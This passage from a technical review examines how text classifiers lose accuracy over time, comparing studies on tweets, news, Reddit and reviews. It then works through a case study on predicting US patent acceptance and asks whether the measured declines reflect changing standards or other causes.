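| 2016 | | | 70.3 | 69.3 | 78.9 |
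| 2017 | | | | 68.6 | 78.3 |
| 2018 | | | | | 80.0 |

All four models tested on both 2018 and 2019 tweets scored about 10 points higher on the 2019 tweets, so those tweets must have been easier for RoBERTa. Agarwal and Nenkova point out that Twitter's longer character limit, introduced in late 2017, led to longer tweets with more names in them. This cannot fully explain the gain, since scores did not rise in 2018.

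The deterioration score for this matrix is +3.2, so the model appears to improve with age. Without the 2019 test column, the score is −0.5, an apparent decline, so the direction of the trend depends on a single test year. Leaving out that column changes the adaptation score only from 1.4 to 1.6.

The matrix has no diagonal because 2,000 labelled tweets a year were too few to set some aside for testing within the training period. The deterioration scores therefore don't include any loss that occurs as soon as the training period ends. Agarwal and Nenkova recommend choosing a model's settings on data from the training period. They found that using data from the test period, as some earlier researchers had done, could exaggerate the gain from newer training data.

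### Eight tasks with one model

Luu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, so the sizes of the performance losses they measured are now mostly of historical interest. Within each task, all training sets were about the same size, and each score is an average of five runs. The table compares the earliest and latest periods for their seven classification tasks and omits an eighth task, summarising news articles. "Old" and "new" refer to the period of the training data.

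| Task | Years | Old model, old test | Old model, new test | New model, new test | Deterioration | Adaptation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician, from a tweet | 2015–2020 | 91.4 | 48.4 | 78.0 | 43.0 | 29.6 |
| Publisher of a news article | 2009–2016 | 94.1 | 52.4 | 88.2 | 41.7 | 35.8 |
| Type of a scientific term | 1980–2016 | 67.9 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 10.7 | 15.3 |
| Conference of an AI paper | 2009–2020 | 79.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
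| Type of a name in a tweet | 2014–2019 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 74.6 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Framing of a news article | 2009–2016 | 27.0 | 26.0 | 33.4 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 2013–2019 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The TD scores, which use all the periods, were highest for politicians' party (7.72 F1 points a year), followed by publisher classification (5.46). They were far lower for news framing (0.98) and names in tweets (0.96), and lowest for Yelp ratings (0.26). Yelp was the only task for which the loss was not significantly related to distance in time, so its score may be noise. Models also did worse on data from before their training period. For example, the 2020 model scored 45.8 on 2015 tweets.

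A model can be out of date even if its score barely drops on newer data. In news framing, the old model scored only 27.0 in its own period, so its score had little room to fall. The score barely changed on the new test, but a model trained on recent articles scored 7.4 points higher there.

The two largest losses are the most interesting for concept shift. In 2015, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. This label shift can explain only a small part of the 2015 model's fall in F1 from 91.4 to 48.4. If the model recognised 94% of Republican tweets and 89% of Democratic ones, a ratio of two to one would give the original F1 of 91.4. Pure label shift would leave those two rates unchanged, so reversing the ratio would lower the F1 only to 89.9.

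The tweets typical of each party must therefore have changed too. The presidency passed from Barack Obama to Donald Trump in January 2017, so an attack on "the president" would have suggested a Republican author in 2015 and a Democratic one in 2020, which would be concept shift. But politicians in 2020 were also writing about people, bills and events that were unknown in 2015. The old model could fail on those tweets even if the same text still indicated the same party, so the scores are consistent with either explanation.

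For the publisher task, Luu and colleagues sampled equal numbers of articles from Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* in every period, which rules out a change in label frequencies. The old model still lost 41.7 points. The publishers may have adopted topics and formats that the model had never seen. Alternatively, a habit typical of one publisher may have become typical of another, which would be concept shift.

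Luu and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They distinguish "task shift", a change in the relationship between texts and labels, from "language shift", a change in how people write, but call the two "difficult to disentangle" and do not try to separate them. As a rough indicator of covariate shift, they measure how many of the 10,000 most frequent words two periods share. The correlation between this overlap and the scores is 0.84 for politicians' party and 0.14 for Yelp. But any gradual change in the labels would also grow with distance in time, so even a high correlation is weak evidence that changes in vocabulary caused the loss.

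### Tasks whose correct labels stay the same

Agarwal and Nenkova chose tasks in which the correct label should not depend on the date. For example, a person's name in a tweet is still a person's name five years later. If that assumption holds, there is no concept shift, and any drop in performance must come from changes in the texts, the label frequencies or both.

They used four English tasks: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters to sentences from the *New York Times*, sorting the newspaper's articles into eight sections, and identifying negative product reviews on Amazon. Except for the tweets, the data covered 18 years, divided into three-year periods. The table compares RoBERTa with a smaller network that had no pretraining and started from random word representations. Scores are in F1 points, and asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

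| Task | Deterioration score, no pretraining | Deterioration score, RoBERTa | Adaptation score, no pretraining | Adaptation score, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | −6.6* | +3.2 | 6.4* | 1.4* |
| Capital letters | −1.5* | −1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4* |
| Negative reviews | −0.2 | +2.5* | 9.0* | 2.5* |
| Newspaper sections | −5.7* | −3.7* | 16.7* | 5.8* |

With RoBERTa, only the newspaper task showed significant deterioration. On the review task, a model trained on reviews from 2001–2003 scored higher on later reviews, with 69.9 on the next three years and 73.9 on 2016–2018. It was still 5 points behind a model trained on 2013–2015, which scored 78.9 on the 2016–2018 reviews.

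This also explains most of the apparent conflict with Luu and colleagues, who report losses on nearly every task. The two studies differ mostly in which quantity they call "deterioration". Luu and colleagues' TD score measures the benefit of training on the right period, and both studies find that benefit. All four of RoBERTa's adaptation scores are positive and significant.

Both networks were given the same documents and the same correct labels, but the one without pretraining deteriorated much more. The networks also differ in design, so it is fairer to compare two versions of the smaller one. Starting it from GloVe, a set of word representations learned from web text, changed its deterioration score from −6.6 to −1.3 for names and from −5.7 to −2.7 for newspaper sections. Knowing words that are rare or missing in the labelled examples evidently protects a model. Much of what looks like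 ageing can therefore be covariate shift, where the model lacks vocabulary but the meaning of the texts hasn't changed.

Covariate shift, a change in P(X), may therefore lower one model's performance without harming another's. Over 18 years of product reviews, RoBERTa improved despite such a shift.

The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the assumption about labels is least convincing for predicting newspaper sections, the only task with clear deterioration and the one most exposed to concept shift. Two of the eight sections are called "Business" and "Financial". Editors separate them by convention, and a newspaper can change its conventions over 18 years. Agarwal and Nenkova took the sections from the archive's metadata, and nobody relabelled old articles by later standards.

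Changes in label frequency could also affect the scores. Reviews are scored by F1 on the negative class, which, like the spam filter's F1, tends to rise when that class becomes more common. This could explain some of the apparent improvement with age. More names per tweet could similarly raise the Twitter scores.

A RoBERTa model "trained on 2001–2003" was also exposed to a lot of later English, because its pretraining text extends to 2019. Agarwal and Nenkova checked whether this overlap explained the lack of deterioration. GloVe and ELMo, another pretrained representation, both predate the reviews from 2016–2018, but models built on them also improved on those reviews. Conversely, RoBERTa deteriorated on newspaper sections even though its pretraining covered the test years. Overlap is therefore unlikely to explain the main pattern. It is still unclear how a model with no exposure to later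 text would perform, since nobody pretrained the same network on corpora that ended in different years.

### Month by month on Reddit

Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, used a much finer timescale. Their model predicts which of five political forums on Reddit a comment comes from. The forums include one for supporters of Donald Trump, one for libertarians and one for the far left. For each of the 36 months from March 2017 to February 2020, they fine-tuned BERT on 20,000 comments and set aside 5,000 others for testing. All five forums contributed equally in every month, so label frequencies never changed. They tested every model on every month, for a total of 1,296 evaluations.

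To account for differences in difficulty between test sets, they trained a control model on the same number of comments, drawn evenly from all 36 months. They expressed each score as a percentage above or below the control's score on the same test set. This lets them compare one model's results across months without mistaking a run of hard comments for the effect of time since training.

Models did best on comments from the month they were trained on, beating the control by 5.09% on average. The absolute gain was modest, with average F1 rising from 43.2 to 45.4, where guessing would give 20. On comments from one month later, the advantage shrank to 1.11%. Over the longest gap, the April 2017 model was 8.3% behind the control on comments from December 2019, and the December 2019 model was 10.3% behind on comments from April 2017.

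Some of the steep drop after one month is probably real, because political talk follows the news. But comments in the same month's training and test sets may also come from the same discussions or users, which would give the in-period model an advantage that has little to do with changing language. Deterioration is measured from the in-period score, so if that score is inflated, every later drop will look larger than it should.

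Röttger and Pierrehumbert also report that models did better on past months than on future ones, with a very small p-value. But in the nine months for which they print individual scores, models did better on the future month in 22 of the 36 matched pairs, so any advantage for past months is probably slight.

Their most useful result here concerns vocabulary. They compared a language model updated with a given month's news comments to one without the update, and looked for word fragments in names that the updated model predicted much better. Most reflected specific events, such as the confirmation of Brett Kavanaugh to the US Supreme Court in October 2018. Of 4,120 such fragments, 66% appeared in more than one of the forums in the same month, and the frequent ones tended to appear in all of them. When Trump dismissed Rex Tillerson as secretary of state, for example, different forums used Tillerson's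 name but disagreed about him. Although the texts had visibly changed, the new names did little to reveal which forum a comment came from.

### Headlines and paper titles

The Wild-Time collection of Yao and colleagues includes one text task besides the arXiv titles described earlier: sorting *Huffington Post* headlines into 11 categories, such as business, crime and travel. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was trained on headlines from 2012–2015. Its accuracy was 79.4% on held-out headlines from those years and 70.4% on headlines from 2016–2018. This 9.0-point drop is slightly larger than the one on the arXiv titles.

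Much of the loss on headlines came quickly. The three later years averaged 70.4% and the worst was 68.7%, so the best can have been at most 73.8%, which is at least 5.6 points below the in-period score. Together with the Reddit results, this suggests that the drop from in-period to later data can be larger than the changes that follow, which a straight-line summary like TD would hide.

These two falls are a poor guide to how classifiers age in general, because Yao and colleagues included a data set only if performance dropped substantially between the training and test years. They considered a set of weather records but left it out because it showed no clear gap, and the Yelp result would not have qualified either. This is a sensible way to test methods meant to reduce the gap, but an average over data sets chosen for their losses cannot show how common such losses are.

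They also restricted the headlines to categories that appear in every year. This prevents trivial failures on new categories, but it also removes one way a real classification scheme goes out of date. They list not separating covariate shift from concept drift as a limitation.

### Do the best-fitting models decay fastest?

Holzinger and Colletti argue more generally that the models that fit their training period most closely lose accuracy fastest, because the features that best separate the categories are also the most specific to their time. Their 2026 experiments cover many more types of model than the earlier ones, so the claim is worth checking against their own figures.

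Their matrices differ from the others in that each model is trained on all data up to a cutoff, not on a single period. This resembles how organisations retrain, but later models then have more data as well as newer data, and comparing scores within one column cannot separate the two effects. The main summary is "decay", a form of deterioration equal to the average in-period score minus the average score on all later periods, with the sign reversed for error measures.

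One text task is to predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its wording, using 300,000 reviews from 2014–2023. Models are scored by squared error, calculated separately for each star rating and then averaged, so a change in the number of five-star reviews has no direct effect. Lower is better. The table shows five of the 19 models. The top three were trained on word representations from an unchanged RoBERTa, and the bottom two are unchanged pretrained networks with only a small final layer trained on the reviews.

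| Model | In-period error | Later error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, reads word by word | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Small transformer | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Feed-forward network, ignores word order | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| DeBERTa-v3, unchanged | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| BERT, unchanged | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The results across all 19 models give the claim some support. The correlation between in-period error and the later increase in error is about −0.5, so models that fitted better tended to decay more. Part of this correlation is arithmetic. The increase is the later error minus the in-period error, so anything that happens to lower a model's in-period error will make its decay look larger.

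The six models with the lowest in-period error also had the lowest later error, even though their error rose more than that of the other models. Holzinger and Colletti's practical lesson, that the best model at training time is often the least robust in use, therefore needs qualifying. DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest model, but it made larger errors on later reviews than any of those six. The order did change among models trained only on the first half of 2014, where the recurrent networks ended up with larger errors than the feed-forward ones, 1.10 against 0.99 on average. With training data up to early 2017, the recurrent networks again had the smaller errors.

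The pattern reverses on their arXiv task, which covered 2000 to 2025. Of 20 models, 18 lost between 2.5 and 3.7 points of AUC on later years. DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, both unchanged pretrained networks, lost 6.5 and 7.3 points. They also had the lowest in-period scores, at about 92 to 93, while most of the others scored between 96 and 98. DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest model on reviews but one of the least steady on papers, so steadiness seems to depend more on the match between model and task than on the model alone.

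Holzinger and Colletti describe the arXiv losses as small and uniform, and they are when measured in AUC. But when AUC is close to 100, a small drop can mean a large relative increase in ranking errors. One recurrent network's AUC fell from 98.1 to 95.2, so the share of paper pairs it ranked wrongly rose from 1.9% to 4.8%, a factor of about 2.5.

Overall, in Holzinger and Colletti's figures, models that fit the training period closely often lose more performance later, but seldom enough to make a looser fit the better choice. They caution that the types of model also differed in size, that they ran no formal significance tests, and that they did not isolate the features responsible for the losses.

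### Identical matrices from different causes

The obstacle to diagnosing concept shift from a train-test matrix is more basic than any flaw in these studies. Two archives with different histories can produce exactly the same matrix, as in this invented example with two categories:

| | Tested on early period | Tested on later period |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on early period | 86% | 54% |
| Trained on later period | 54% | 86% |

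One archive holds two kinds of document, and only their mix changed, with the share of the first kind falling from 90% to 10%. Each model correctly classifies 90% of the kind that was common in its training data and guesses on the other kind, getting half right. The early model's accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% in its own period and 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54% in the later one.

In the other archive, the texts stayed the same, but a new standard reversed the correct label for 44% of them. The early model still classifies 86% of the texts whose labels did not change correctly. Among the texts whose labels were reversed, it is right only on the 14% it used to get wrong, so its accuracy on the later period is again 54%. Deterioration and adaptation gain are both 32 points in each archive, and the average over all four cells is also the same in both.

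Larger training sets or more test years would not distinguish between these two explanations. Balancing the categories, as in the publisher and Reddit experiments, rules out a change in label frequencies but neither of these explanations. Choosing tasks with supposedly stable labels means assuming, without evidence, that the labels are stable.

A matrix with no differences is easier to interpret. If the correct labels for many texts had changed, a model trained on recent examples should have learned the new labels and beaten one trained on older examples when tested on recent data. Yelp showed no adaptation gain between the earliest and latest years, which is reasonable evidence against a large concept shift in how reviewers' wording related to their star ratings, at least in the features GPT-2 could learn.

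When there is a gain, telling the two archives apart requires a comparison that is not in the matrix. Researchers could compare error rates on similar texts from both periods, as in the like-for-like term of the decomposition, or have the same documents labelled under the old and new standards. None of the five studies did either, so none of the losses they measured can be attributed to concept shift.

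## Patent applications: a case study with filing years and subject codes

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In the United States, the inventor files an application with the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), where an examiner decides whether the invention is useful, new and not obvious. A classifier that predicts this decision from the application's text learns to imitate the standard examiners apply, which can change over time.

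*The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues, 2022) contains 4,518,263 applications filed between January 2004 and December 2018. Each application has 34 data fields. Some contain text, such as the abstract, the full description and the claims, the numbered statements that define what the patent would protect. Others contain the filing date, the date the patent issued or the applicant abandoned the application, the examiner, and subject codes from the International Patent Classification (IPC). An IPC subclass names a technical field, such as H04W for wireless communication. The dataset has 637 subclasses, but the 20 most common cover half of the accepted applications filed from 2011 to 2016.

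Many earlier collections are a poor basis for studying acceptance because they contain only granted patents, with no rejected applications for comparison. The text of a granted patent also partly reflects the examination, since applicants often rewrite their claims after the examiner objects. A classifier given the final text of successful applications and the original text of unsuccessful ones could score well just by recognising signs of revision. Suzgun and colleagues avoid this by using the application as submitted for both groups.

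An application's published text may not match the original text exactly. The USPTO generally publishes an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, and *Towards Comprehensive Patent Approval Predictions* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2022) treats the published text as one of possibly several versions. The published text is still much closer to what the examiner first read than a granted patent is.

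### Accepted, rejected and pending

An application counts as accepted if the USPTO has granted the patent. Rejection is harder to define, because an applicant can reply and reopen the case even after a "final rejection". Suzgun and colleagues therefore label an application as rejected only if the examiner rejected it at least once and the applicant then abandoned it, either by missing the reply deadline or by declaring it abandoned. They label all other applications as pending.

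This definition is sensible, but it makes the label depend on the applicant as well as the examiner. Two applicants may receive the same objection to the same text, and one may pay for another round while the other gives up. If companies lose interest in a technology and stop replying, more applications in that field will be labelled rejected even though the examiners are no stricter. An acceptance is also ambiguous, since the examiner may have agreed only after the applicant narrowed the claims.

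Gao, Hou and colleagues use labels that are closer to the examiner's own judgement. They take the examiner's decision on whether each claim is new and match it to the published version of the text. The applicant's later actions do not affect the label. About 80% of the 9.5 million claims in their data are approved.

### How well the text predicts the outcome

Suzgun and colleagues trained separate classifiers for nine common subclasses, using applications filed from 2011 to 2016. They left out pending cases and continuations, which are follow-up applications for an invention claimed in an earlier one. They trained on a random 85% of the applications and tested on the rest. Every test set contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected applications, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

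The table shows their results for classifiers that take the claims as input. Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from individual words and ignores their order. The middle column gives the better of two versions, and the last column gives the best of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa.

| Subclass | Naive Bayes | BERT family |
|---|---|---|
| G06F, digital data processing | 64.0% | 63.4% |
| G06Q, data processing for business | 64.0% | 63.3% |
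| H04N, pictorial communication | 62.5% | 62.8% |
| H04L, transmission of digital information | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| H01L, semiconductor devices | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| A61B, diagnosis and surgery | 59.3% | 61.2% |
| G01N, analysis of materials | 58.1% | 61.0% |
| A61K, medical preparations | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| H04W, wireless communication | 57.8% | 59.2% |

Naive Bayes averaged 60.7% and the BERT family averaged 61.5%. A convolutional network had the best score in five of the nine subclasses, but no classifier for a single subclass exceeded 64%.

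Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the BERT models may have learned little beyond which words occur. Much of the relevant information is also probably missing from the text, because an examiner compares the application with earlier inventions, which the classifiers had no access to. The models could, however, extract other information from patents. Given only the claims of an accepted application, DistilBERT chose the correct subclass out of 637 in 63.4% of cases, and the correct subclass was among its top five choices in 90.2%.

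Low accuracy makes decline hard to study. For H04W, scores ranged from 55.2% to 59.7% across all models, on both abstracts and claims, so a classifier in that field can lose at most about 10 points before it is no better than guessing. Chance could also account for small changes. With 2,000 test applications a year, the standard error would be about 1.1 points for each score and about 1.5 for the difference between two years. Suzgun and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once and give no error bars.

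### Testing on earlier and later years

To study change over time, Suzgun and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on applications from 2011 to 2013 and tested it on earlier and later ones, with separate results for each subclass. Accuracy fell over time in most subclasses. It fell faster in H01L and H04W, which they describe as fast-moving fields, than in A61B, which they consider more developed. They published the results as curves without a table of values, so it is hard to compare the falls with the likely random variation.

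The 2023 version of *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* also points to faster change in G06Q from 2014, which it tentatively links to the growth of financial technology and of products sold between businesses. The US Supreme Court's *Alice* decision, which affected software patents, came the same year.

Suzgun and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of changing acceptance standards. They also describe it, more cautiously, as a change in "the features that predict patent acceptance". The evidence supports this second description well, but features can stop predicting acceptance for reasons unrelated to the standards.

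### What fixing the subclass and balancing the classes achieve

Reporting each subclass separately excludes the effect of growth in fields that are harder to predict.

Label shift alone cannot explain a change in accuracy on balanced test sets. Accuracy on a balanced set is the average of two rates, the share of accepted applications classified correctly and the share of rejected applications classified correctly, and label shift changes neither.

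However, balancing can also hide a real change in standards. Suppose applications come in two equally common kinds, A and B, and the classifier predicts acceptance for A and rejection for B. Examiners then become stricter and halve the odds of acceptance for both kinds.

| | Chance of acceptance, A | Chance of acceptance, B | Overall grant rate | Accuracy on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
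| Before | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60.0% |
| After | 43% | 25% | 34% | 60.0% |

P(Y|X) has fallen sharply for every text, which is concept shift by the usual definitions, but the balanced score is the same to one decimal place. The test detects a change in standards only if the change affects some kinds of application more than others. A flat curve, such as a slow-moving field might show, is therefore weak evidence that examiners have remained equally strict.

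### New wording within a subclass

Neither precaution accounts for changes in vocabulary within a field. An H04W application from 2017 may describe technology that hardly existed in 2012, and a classifier trained on the older texts could fail on it even if examiners judged applications from both years by the same standard. This would be covariate shift, and it would be greatest in fast-moving fields, so it could explain the contrast between H04W and A61B just as well as changing standards could.

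Suzgun and colleagues sampled 500 applications a year from each of the nine subclasses for 2008–2018, embedded the abstracts with a language model trained on patents, and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The average for G06Q moved over the years, which they say might be consistent with covariate shift. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can distort distances, so the plot cannot show how large the change was. G06Q is also the subclass in which they suspected that acceptance criteria had changed, and its texts appear to have changed too.

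Length is another possible cause. In *DAPFAM* (2025), a dataset for testing patent search, the average patent text grew longer between 1990 and 2020. BERT can read at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, while the claims in the Harvard dataset average 1,272 tokens. If claims keep growing, a classifier that reads only the beginning will miss more of each application.

### Transfer between fields

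In the second study that uses metadata, Suzgun and colleagues compared subclasses instead of years. They took the DistilBERT model trained on each subclass and tested it on the others. Most models did poorly outside their own subclass, but transfer was better between related subclasses such as G06F and H04L. H04L was unusual because most models did well on its applications and the model trained on it did well on other subclasses.

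They conclude that acceptance criteria depend on the technical demands of each field. This is plausible, since a medical preparation and a data network raise different questions, but differences in vocabulary could again explain the result. A model trained on semiconductor patents learns which words tend to accompany acceptance there, and few of those words appear in applications for medical preparations. Related fields share both words and standards, so better transfer between them could come from either.

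They suggest that H04L may be an exception because its examiners judge general quality more than specific engineering details. Another possibility is that networking terms appear in applications from many fields. Comparing applications with similar wording but different subclass codes would help decide between these explanations.

### Earlier inventions accumulate

An invention has to be new when the application is filed. Examiners look for prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications that disclose the same thing, and the amount of prior art grows every week. If two companies file nearly identical claims four years apart, an examiner applying the same rule to both may grant the first and reject the second because the first is now prior art.

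Prior art is an unrecorded cause for a classifier that uses only the text, like the mix of strict and lenient reviewers in the earlier example. P(Y|X) falls as more applications have close predecessors, but P(Y|X, prior art) stays the same, so the fall is not a change in acceptance standards. Prior art presumably accumulates fastest in the most active fields, which makes it a third explanation for the faster decline in H01L and H04W.

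Gao, Hou and colleagues designed a classifier to address this problem. From a pool of 3.7 million granted patents, they found the five most similar to each application, considering only patents granted before its filing date. They then compared each claim in the application with every claim in those five patents and recorded the highest similarity. The same wording can therefore get a different score depending on when the applicant filed it.

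They trained on applications filed from April 2016 to February 2017 and tested on those from November 2017 to June 2019. These are their main results, where 50 is no better than guessing:

| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text only (BERT) | 61.8 |
| Handcrafted features only | 60.5 |
| Text and features | 63.7 |
| Text and features, with a penalty | 64.1 |

The penalty discourages the model from predicting a higher chance of approval for claims more similar to earlier ones. The features also include the patent class, the number of references the applicant cited and several measures of writing. Gao, Hou and colleagues do not report a result for adding the similarity score alone, so the gain of about two points is an upper estimate of what knowledge of prior art contributed, at least as measured by this score.

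The score is also an imperfect measure of novelty. Claims that closely resembled an earlier claim were less likely to be approved, as expected, but applications that resembled earlier patents as whole documents were more likely to be. Gao, Hou and colleagues believe the document score mostly reflects good drafting. The pool also leaves out foreign patents and scientific articles, which count as prior art.

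Gao, Hou and colleagues found that even the text-only BERT gave lower scores to claims that were similar to earlier ones, although it had no access to those earlier claims. It may have learned which ideas were already common in its training period, and that information goes out of date as new patents issue. But they used a single split by date and had no test set from the training period, so their results cannot show whether a classifier with access to the prior art ages more slowly.

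A filing date alone appears to be of little use. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scaling*, tested language models from 2023, including GPT-4, on claims from applications filed since 2018. They tested each model with and without the filing date, using two styles of prompt. Adding the date lowered the F1 score in 11 of 16 comparisons and raised it in five. These models are now well out of date, but the result is unsurprising because a filing date helps only if the model has information about what had already been invented by then.

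### Applications still undecided

Suzgun and colleagues took the outcomes from USPTO records as of February 2021. By then, the office had had ten years to decide an application from January 2011, but only a little over two to decide one from December 2018. For applications filed between 2011 and 2016, the ratio of pending to rejected applications rises with each filing year. Dropping the pending cases therefore removes more of the later applications and leaves those that were decided quickly.

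If accepted applications simply took longer to decide than rejected ones, balancing the classes would correct for this, because only their proportions would change. Balancing is not enough when the delay also depends on the text. This invented example again has 1,000 applications of each kind, and the classifier predicts acceptance for A and rejection for B.

| | A, accepted | A, rejected | B, accepted | B, rejected | Accuracy |
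|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes known | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 | 60% |
| Recent filings, undecided cases dropped | 420 | 360 | 360 | 420 | 54% |

In the second row, 30% of A's eventual acceptances and 30% of B's eventual rejections are still undecided, compared with 10% of A's eventual rejections and B's eventual acceptances. Accepted and rejected applications are equally common in both rows, so balancing them changes nothing. Accuracy drops by six points even though no examiner treated any application differently. If the delays were reversed, accuracy would rise instead, and the published results don't show which way the real delays work.

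The same delay affects other patent statistics. *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs* (2025) shows an apparent fall in US grants for filing years 2019–2023 and attributes it to the time between filing and grant.

The solution is to follow every case for the same length of time. *Graph-model gains, edge dependence, and the value of correct claim structure* (2026), a study that predicts which patents will be litigated, counts only lawsuits filed within five years of the grant and checks the results with a ten-year window. For the Harvard dataset, researchers could record whether each application had been accepted, abandoned or neither four years after filing. Every application from 2016 or earlier was filed at least four years before February 2021. Researchers could also update the undecided cases using a later release of USPTO's *Patent Examination Research Dataset*,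 which covers applications filed through December 2021.

Delay also affects the training labels. In early 2014, many applications from 2011–2013 would still have been undecided, so nobody could have trained the 2011–2013 classifier then with the labels it eventually had. The litigation study is similar, because its test patents date from 2010 but the five-year outcomes for its training patents extend to 2012. Such classifiers can still be used to study how the relationship between texts and outcomes changed, but their accuracy is not a fair estimate of what a real user would have achieved.

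### Filing year or issue year?

The last of the three metadata studies uses a single DistilBERT classifier for all subclasses. Its input consists of the title, the abstract, the IPC subclass and what Suzgun and colleagues call the "issue year". It was 62% accurate overall on a balanced test set of applications filed from 2011 to 2016. This table compares its results in three subclasses with those of the separate DistilBERT models that read only abstracts:

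| Subclass | Separate model | Single model with metadata |
|---|---|---|
| G06F | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| H04N | 62.0% | 61.9% |
| G06Q | 61.2% | 57% |

The single model did better in one field, worse in another and about the same in the third. The comparison is rough, because a test set that is balanced overall may not be balanced within each subclass. It also does not isolate the effect of the metadata, because the single model was given the title and trained on applications from every field.

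The issue year is a more serious concern. According to the paper's glossary, the issue date is the day an application becomes a patent, so nobody knows it at filing, and an abandoned application never gets one. If the field had been blank for every rejected application, the classifier could have reached nearly 100% accuracy by checking whether it was empty. Its accuracy was 62%, so it is very unlikely that the field was blank for all of them.

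"Issue year" here may mean the year of filing or publication, either of which would be harmless. Or rejected applications may have had the year of abandonment in its place, which would still give the classifier information from after the decision. Until someone checks the code, it is safer not to treat the 62% as a forecast made at filing. New work can easily avoid the ambiguity, because the public repository for *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* stores the filing, issue and abandonment dates separately and selects training and validation data by filing date.

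In a Stanford student project, *A NLP Approach to Understanding Patent Acceptance Criteria*, Kearns, Khosla and Wittenbrink did use the filing year. They took a balanced sample of about 26,000 applications from the group within G06F that covers databases and information retrieval, and added the examiner's identity and then the filing year to DistilBERT.

| Input | With the abstract | With the claims | Without text |
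|---|---|---|---|
| No metadata | 60.8% | 61.8% | |
| Examiner | 62.0% | 62.4% | |
| Examiner and filing year | 62.1% | 63.3% | 57.6% |
| Examiner, filing year and examiner's past acceptance rate | 63.1% | 63.3% | 58.3% |

Metadata alone predicted the outcome noticeably better than chance. Adding the filing year to the abstract improved accuracy by only 0.1 points, and adding it to the claims improved accuracy by 0.9, while each score has a standard error of about 0.8. Kearns and colleagues report the best validation score from ten rounds of training, which biases all the figures slightly upward.

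They describe acceptance criteria as varying substantially by year and examiner, but they plot acceptance rates, which can differ between years because the applications differ. Their sample was balanced overall but not within each year, so the filing year could help prediction just by indicating how common acceptances were that year. An interaction between wording and year, where the same wording raises the chance of acceptance in one year and lowers it in another, would be evidence of a specific change in standards. They did not test for this.

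The examiner result matters more for interpreting the decline. It suggests that patent examiners differ in strictness, so a change in who examines a field's applications could be mistaken for a change in standards.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Most of the information needed to test these explanations is already in the dataset.

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| New wording within a subclass | Error rates on similar texts from both periods |
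| More prior art | Similar texts that are also equally close to earlier patents |
| Different examiners | Decisions by the same examiners in both periods |
| Missing late outcomes | Outcomes at the same time after filing |
| Applicants giving up sooner | Examiners' decisions on individual claims |

Researchers would first need to fix the outcome window, because missing outcomes would distort every other comparison. They would then hold back some applications from 2011–2013 to measure in-period accuracy, and repeat the training several times to see how much the scores vary by chance.

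The next step is the like-for-like comparison described earlier, which reweights the two periods to a shared distribution of texts. Researchers should run it within each subclass, using both the actual mix of outcomes and a balanced one, because balancing can hide a general tightening. If error rates on similar texts are the same in both periods, changes in wording are enough to explain the decline. If they differ, researchers can add each application's similarity to earlier patents as a variable and see how much of the difference remains.

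Researchers could also use the similarity score for a more direct test, comparing an application from 2012 first with the patents that existed in 2012 and then with those that existed in 2016. The application's text is the same in both comparisons, so any increase in the score comes from the growth of prior art. A model that includes the score could then estimate how much that growth would have reduced the application's chance of acceptance.

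Comparing decisions by the same examiners will be harder. The dataset has about 2.15 million applications from 2011–2016 and 10,484 examiners, or roughly 34 applications per examiner per year before any exclusions. That is too few to compare how one examiner treated similar texts in two different years, though researchers could pool the differences across many examiners. Subject codes also need care because the boundaries of a subclass can change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), which tests the prediction of subject codes on patents, uses current codes for patents from every year, and a study of acceptance could do the same.

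*Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (2025) supplies the missing prior art. It uses G06F applications from 2014 and 2015 that also appear in the Harvard dataset. The model receives a claim and the passages that the examiner cited against the application, and decides whether the claim is new. The researchers matched the numbers of novel and non-novel claims within each range of word counts to stop the model from relying on length. Because the input includes the cited passages, growth in prior art no longer has to appear as a change in P(Y|X). But two filing years are too few to study change over time.

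*Is It Novel and Why?* (2026) does something similar with European applications, matching each part of a claim to the passage that discloses it. Few applications were suitable for such detailed labels. The researchers began with 364,000 and kept 4,400, about 1.2%, after discarding those with missing documents, references they could not locate or objections on other grounds. Applications with such complete records may be unusual in other ways, so a study over time would have to check that the same kinds of application were kept in every year.

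None of these studies compares error rates on similar applications from different years, so it remains unknown how much of the decline that Suzgun and colleagues found is due to changing standards.

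## Natural experiments: rules and categories that change on a known date

None of the experiments so far could hold the texts constant while the labelling standard changed. This sometimes happens when a court, a government office or a library adopts a new rule on a known date, with thousands of documents already waiting for a decision. Their writers worked under the old rule and could not have adapted the documents to the new one. If comparable documents from this backlog get different labels before and after the change, new wording cannot be the reason.

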